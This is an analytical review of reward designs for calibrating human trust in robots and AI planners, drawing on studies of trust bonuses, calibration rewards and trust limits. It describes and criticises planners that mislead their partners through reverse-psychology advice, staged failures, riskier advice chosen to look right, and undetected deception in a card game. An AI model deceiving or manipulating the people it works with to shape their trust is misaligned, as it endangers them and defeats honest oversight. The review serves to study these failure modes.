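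Changing the assumption about people works better than adding the bonus. A planner that assumes disuse gives honest advice without any bonus, and trust reaches 0.48. Its payoff is also higher unless at least 47% of people follow reverse psychology. The planner that assumes reverse psychology and receives the bonus never has the highest payoff, whatever the mix of the two kinds of people.

The simulation doesn't show inflated trust, since even a trust level of 0.48 is well below the 75% accuracy of honest advice. But the bonus applies at every level of trust, and a correct recommendation earns the same amount whether the human's trust is 0.2 or 0.95.

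*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) used a similar bonus with people. In the study, 46 participants searched 100 simulated houses while a drone advised them when to send an armored robot in first. The drone's planner assumed reverse psychology, and its bonus shrank slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of houses left.

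The Beta model predicted people's reported trust with a typical error of 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the experiment had no comparison group without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus raised trust. Bhat and colleagues also don't report whether distrustful people did the opposite of the advice or just made their own choice. These are hard to tell apart with only two options, because anyone who rejects one has to take the other.

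### When the bonus favors riskier advice

The bonus depends on whether the advice matched what the team found, which isn't always the same as whether the advice was good. For example, recommending a seat belt is good advice even if the drive turns out to be uneventful.

The published costs show how much this matters at a single site. Suppose the human always follows the robot, and ignore any effect on later sites. If *d* is the chance of a threat, wearing gear costs 50 + 11*d* on average and going without costs 6 + 104*d*. Gear is therefore worth wearing when *d* is above 44/93, or about 0.473.

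With a bonus of *λ*, the robot recommends gear only if

93*d* − 44 + *λ*(2*d* − 1) > 0.

At the first site *λ* is 30.2, and the threshold rises to 0.484. The change is tiny because gear happens to be worth wearing at close to even odds, so the advice that is better for the human is nearly always more likely to look right, too.

That changes when injuries are more serious. If health has five times the weight, gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat is above 9.0%, but with the first-site bonus the robot recommends it only above 13.5%. At a site with a 12% chance of a threat, sending the human in without gear loses 14.7 more points on average than recommending it. The robot still sends the human in without gear, because that advice has an 88% chance of looking right and raises the expected bonus by 23.0 points.

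If threats are evenly spread, about one site in 22 falls in this range. By the fifth site, the bonus has shrunk enough that the threshold is back to 0.100. A larger bonus would push the threshold closer to 0.5, no matter how serious the injuries are.

The human's trust could then accurately reflect how often the advice matches what they find but be too high for how well the advice protects them. Nobody has tested this effect with people, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss it.

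### Limiting what the bonus can cost

Two years later, the same researchers wrote that it was still unclear how to design such a bonus. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) gives the designer a way to limit how much task reward the robot gives up for trust.

Their method assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of trust. When trust moves from one state to another, the robot receives

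*γ* × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where *γ* is the discount factor. Over a whole mission the intermediate terms cancel. If the mission has *N* rounds, what remains is *γ*^*N* times the final potential, minus the initial one. All plans start from the same state, so only the final potential can make one plan's total bonus larger than another's. If that difference can't exceed *ε* points, the planner will never give up more than *ε* points of task payoff to earn it.

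In the version they simulated, the potential grows in proportion to the successes the human has seen. The task was again to search for threats, and the human followed the reverse psychology model. With *ε* = 0, the robot switched to bad advice when trust fell below about 0.5. With *ε* = 30, it gave honest advice at lower levels of trust too, and with *ε* = 300 it did so in most cases.

This limits the team's losses but not the level of trust. The limit may also be fairly loose, because 30 points is nearly a third of the health penalty for meeting a threat without gear.

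### A reward for accurate beliefs

A calibration reward gives the robot an incentive to bring the person's beliefs about its abilities close to the truth, whether by raising or lowering them. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) built one into a planner called the Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP (TICC-POMDP).

The planner treats three things as hidden: what the human wants, what the human can do, and what the human believes the robot can do. It represents the last with a count of successes and a count of failures for each of the robot's actions. For example, four successes and one failure for picking up a cup represent a belief that the robot succeeds at it 80% of the time. Each new success or failure adds one to the matching count.

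The calibration reward is the overlap between the believed and the true chances of success and failure. If the robot's reliability is *p* and the person's estimate is *q*, the overlap is

min(*p*, *q*) + min(1 − *p*, 1 − *q*) = 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

The reward is 1 for a perfect estimate and loses 0.1 for every 10 percentage points of error in either direction.

The robot can also teach people about its limits. It may fail on purpose, as the table-clearing robot did, but Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the failure with a gesture. In their experiment, the robot showed that it couldn't pick up an item by hovering over it.

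The calibration reward gives the robot a reason to stage failures, because this misleading evidence can make a person's belief more accurate faster than genuine attempts can. Suppose a person expects the robot to succeed 95% of the time, based on the equivalent of 19 successes and one failure, but its true reliability is 80%. The robot would need about 130 genuine attempts to bring the estimate down to 82%, while four staged failures would bring it down to 79%. A gesture or a plain statement could also correct the estimate, without misleading anyone, if the person believes it.

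With separate counts, the robot can correct a belief about the glass without changing the belief about the bottles, which a single trust score wouldn't allow. But the model leaves out how trust carries over between tasks, which Soh and colleagues measured. A real person who learns that the robot can't pick up sweets may also start to doubt it with cups.

### The shopping experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the planner with a real robot arm and 28 people, 14 for each of two planners. The participant and the robot each had six turns to collect the eight or nine items on a shopping list that only the participant could see. They played five rounds with different lists.

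The participant couldn't pick up bottles of corrosive cleaner, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. Half the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light. The participant had a 50% chance of picking a good cup, and the robot 80%.

The researchers excluded four people who said in the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaner, even though these people couldn't pick it up at all. Among the rest, teams with the TICC-POMDP earned significantly more over the final three rounds (t(22) = 3.474, p = 0.002). The difference is large, at about 1.4 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few people. When the three rounds are taken separately, the difference is significant only in the fourth.

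Participants also reported more trust in this robot after the last round (t(21) = 2.224, p = 0.037). The researchers compared answers to four questions, and the other three showed no significant difference. The trust result wouldn't be significant under the correction for multiple tests that they applied to the task rewards.

The experiment can't show that the calibration reward caused either result. The other robot inferred what the participant wanted, but it lacked a model of what the participant could do, a model of what they believed about the robot, and the calibration reward. A robot that learns its partner can't handle the cleaner will fetch the cleaner itself, and this alone could raise the team's score. To isolate the effect of the calibration reward, the researchers would have needed a third group whose robot had both models but not the reward.

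Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs became more accurate. After each round, participants said whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking up each item, or equally good, and their answers gradually approached the truth. This is a rough test of calibration, because someone who says the robot is better with yellow cups could believe that it succeeds 60% of the time or 100%.

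The planner's own calibration score also rose, but it comes from the counts, which are based on the assumption that people learn from every outcome exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Guo and Yang found that most people weigh failures more heavily. Such a person could still underestimate the robot even when the score is nearly perfect.

### How large the reward has to be

A calibration reward competes with the task payoff, so a small one may change very little. The wine glass shows how this works. With an 80% reliable robot, the team earned 0.39 points on average when the person's estimate was accurate and 0.57 when the person was certain of success. Adding the overlap reward with weight *w*, the planner maximizes

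0.6 × S(12*q* − 9) + *w* × (1 − |*q* − 0.8|).

If the planner could set the person's estimate *q* directly, it would choose these values:

| Weight on calibration | Person's estimate | Team payoff, without the calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.42 |
| 1.65 or more | 80% | 0.39 |

A weight below about 0.33 on the calibration reward has no effect, and the person still ends up certain. With a weight of 1, the reward for a perfect estimate (1 point) is larger than the team's highest average payoff (0.57 points), yet the estimate stays 8 percentage points too high. The result depends on how quickly each term changes near the truth. Raising an estimate of 80% by one percentage point adds about 0.0165 to the payoff, so the calibration reward has to fall by at least that much to offset the gain.

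The required weight depends on the robot's reliability and on how often the planner receives the reward. A weight of about 2.7 would keep the estimate accurate for any reliability in this example, including cases where the planner would otherwise lower it. But if one calibration reward covers three attempts at the glass, the 80% reliable robot needs a weight of about 4.9.

The form of the reward matters too. A penalty on the square of the error, which statisticians often use, barely penalizes a small exaggeration because it is almost flat near the truth. Even with a weight of 10, a squared penalty would leave the estimate at 86%, and no finite weight would bring it to 80%.

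Any calibration reward that works lowers the payoff in this example by up to 0.18 points per glass compared with leaving the person certain. The designer has to decide that accuracy is worth that much, perhaps because the robot's model of itself may be wrong or because people use their opinion of the robot to make later decisions.

### Measuring calibration by results

Many studies of calibration don't ask people what they believe. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure both in largely the same way. They typically vary how good an AI tool is and record how often people follow it.

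Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, define a measure of this kind. Their trust calibration distance is

*T* = |*G* − *g*|,

where *G* is the total reward the team would have earned with the best choice every time and *g* is what it earned. A distance of zero means that the team followed each opinion only when doing so gave the highest reward.

They also built an indicator that predicts the best choice before each decision and shows the team which opinions to trust. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which option works best in each situation. They tested it on data from earlier studies. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos with help from an AI. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1 point. The endoscopists scored 5,979 out of a possible 8,619, which is 2,640 points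 short. The best version of the indicator would have scored 7,858, which is 761 points short.

No doctor saw the indicator, so these figures measure how well an algorithm could have chosen, not what people would have done with its help. The best algorithm also differed between datasets. The method needs quick and accurate feedback on every decision, but a hospital may wait weeks for it.

In the wine glass example, the measure fails as a test for inflated trust because it rates a person who is falsely certain as better calibrated than a person with an accurate estimate. If the person always made the best choice in hindsight, the team would earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points per glass. Compared with that, a person with an accurate estimate of 80% loses 2.01 points, and a person who is falsely certain loses 1.83. Henrique and Santos use "trust" to mean reliance, so the result is consistent with their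 definition, but it isn't about what people believe.

The measure wouldn't work as a calibration reward either. For a fixed series of tasks, *G* doesn't depend on what the team does, so reducing *T* is the same as increasing the team's payoff. A planner with this reward would have the same incentive to inflate trust as before.

Rewarding correct decisions has a similar weakness. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a planner that varies how much a decision aid reveals and is rewarded according to the human's decisions, not their trust. In its reconnaissance task, the aid was 70% reliable. Suppose people have two options, can't tell good advice from bad, and follow the advice with a probability equal to their trust. They decide correctly 58% of the time with a calibrated trust of 0.7 and 70% of the time with complete trust, so the reward favors inflated trust. Showing people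 more of the evidence could change this if it helps them recognize bad advice.

### Upper limits on trust

A simpler safeguard would be to stop the robot from raising trust above a set level. Two planners from 2023 include explicit rules about the level of trust, but neither limits trust based on the robot's reliability.

In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which a robot advises its human partner whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent cheated, but the partner doesn't know this. A robot rewarded only for winning used reverse psychology on distrustful partners, so Yu and colleagues added a bonus proportional to trust. By their formula, the bonus applies only when trust is below 0.5. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the rest of the paper matches the formula.

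Above 0.5, the robot gets no bonus for more trust and no penalty if trust becomes too high. The bonus is 0.49 when trust is 0.49 but drops to zero at 0.5, so the planner can score higher by keeping trust just below 0.5. This limits trust in a way, but the limit would apply even to a robot that is always right.

The bonus also affected the situations in which the robot misled its partner. If the opponent cheated and the robot advised against an accusation, a distrustful partner made one anyway, and the revealed cards showed everyone that the advice was bad. If the opponent played honestly and the robot advised an accusation, the distrustful partner didn't make one, and the cards stayed face down. With the bonus, the robot's successful uses of reverse psychology fell from 3,484 to 192 in the first situation but rose from 454 to 1,468 in the second. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance,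 because deception that nobody detects doesn't damage trust. Under a reward for accurate beliefs about the robot's honesty, undetected deception would count as a failure.

The other planner uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses it to plan routes for a self-driving car that has to visit three places in order. Each road has at most one incident, such as a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, so the route determines which incidents the driver sees the car handle.

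Both rules tested set only minimum levels of trust. Trust had to stay above the bottom of a seven-point scale, and the probability that it was 6 or 7 at the destination had to be at least 50%. In a driving simulator with 21 people, the planned routes met these requirements on 85% of drives, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest routes.

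The same logic could express an upper limit on trust. A designer could require, for example, that the car not enter a road with an oncoming truck while the driver's trust is probably 6 or 7. Yu and colleagues didn't test such a rule. The designer would need a way to convert a rating on a seven-point scale into an expected chance of success, so that the limit matched how well the car handles trucks.

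Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) come closest to a planner with an upper limit on trust. They sketch a reward that is positive when trust moves toward a target *t** and negative when it moves away, but they simulated only the version that raises trust. A single target also can't fit every task if the robot is more reliable on some than on others. Even on one task, a person who gives failures double weight settles at a trust of 0.67 after long experience with an 80% reliable robot. If the target is 0.8, the robot can reach it only by influencing what the person sees, for example by choosing easier tasks or hiding some failures.

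Warning the user may be better than limiting what the robot does. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that subtracts an estimate of an AI's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the difference is above a threshold, the system warns the user that they trust the AI too much and sends a prompt to the language model. If the difference is far enough below zero, the system responds to too little trust. A lower threshold makes the system more sensitive, which suits riskier tasks.

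### The robot's estimate of itself

All these ways of rewarding or enforcing accurate trust compare what the person believes with a figure for the robot's reliability. In Lee and colleagues' planner, the researchers supply the true figure. A target level of trust or a warning system also needs an accurate figure, and if the figure is wrong, the method makes trust less accurate.

The robot in the earlier example is 60% reliable with the wine glass but assumes it is 80% reliable. A strong calibration reward would lead it to raise a person's accurate 60% estimate to 80%. The team's average loss would grow from 0.26 to 1.16 points, but the planner would record perfect calibration.

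In Guo and colleagues' 2021 simulation, whether the planner favored high or low trust also depended on which source of information it treated as correct. With the disuse model, the planner normally treated the robot's own scan as correct and assigned a higher value to high trust. When the researchers made it treat the earlier intelligence report as correct instead, it assigned a higher value to low trust, because it predicted that people would do better on their own.

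The messages that correct trust can also distort it. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) tested such messages in an online search game. In each of ten rounds, people decided whether to accept a robot's findings before they saw its score. One robot did well in every round but warned after the third that it wouldn't be able to identify targets accurately. The number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another robot did badly in every round but apologized and promised to do better, and the number rose from 10 to 18. Both messages led more people to make the choice that the robot's record didn't support.

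These results are preliminary, and after about two rounds people began to ignore the messages. But a robot that accurately reported a mistaken estimate of itself would send the same messages.

A designer could have the planner allow for uncertainty about the robot's reliability, but then the form of the calibration reward matters again. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the robot is 80% reliable and a one in four chance that it is 60% reliable, so its expected reliability is 75%. The overlap reward is highest on average when the person believes 80%, because that is the median. A squared penalty would be lowest on average at the mean, 75%, but it is worse at keeping the task payoff from inflating trust.

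Better data would help, but it takes time to collect. A robot needs about 250 attempts to measure a reliability of 80% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It would need another 250 or so for each kind of object or condition that affects its performance, such as wet glasses.

People can correct for some of a machine's errors about its own reliability if they see the results. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested this with AI advice whose stated confidence was too high, too low or reversed (higher when the advice was less accurate). Participants judged whether each answer was right and learned immediately whether they were correct. Their judgments improved steadily in every condition, including the reversed one. A supervisor who has stopped watching a robot doesn't get this feedback.
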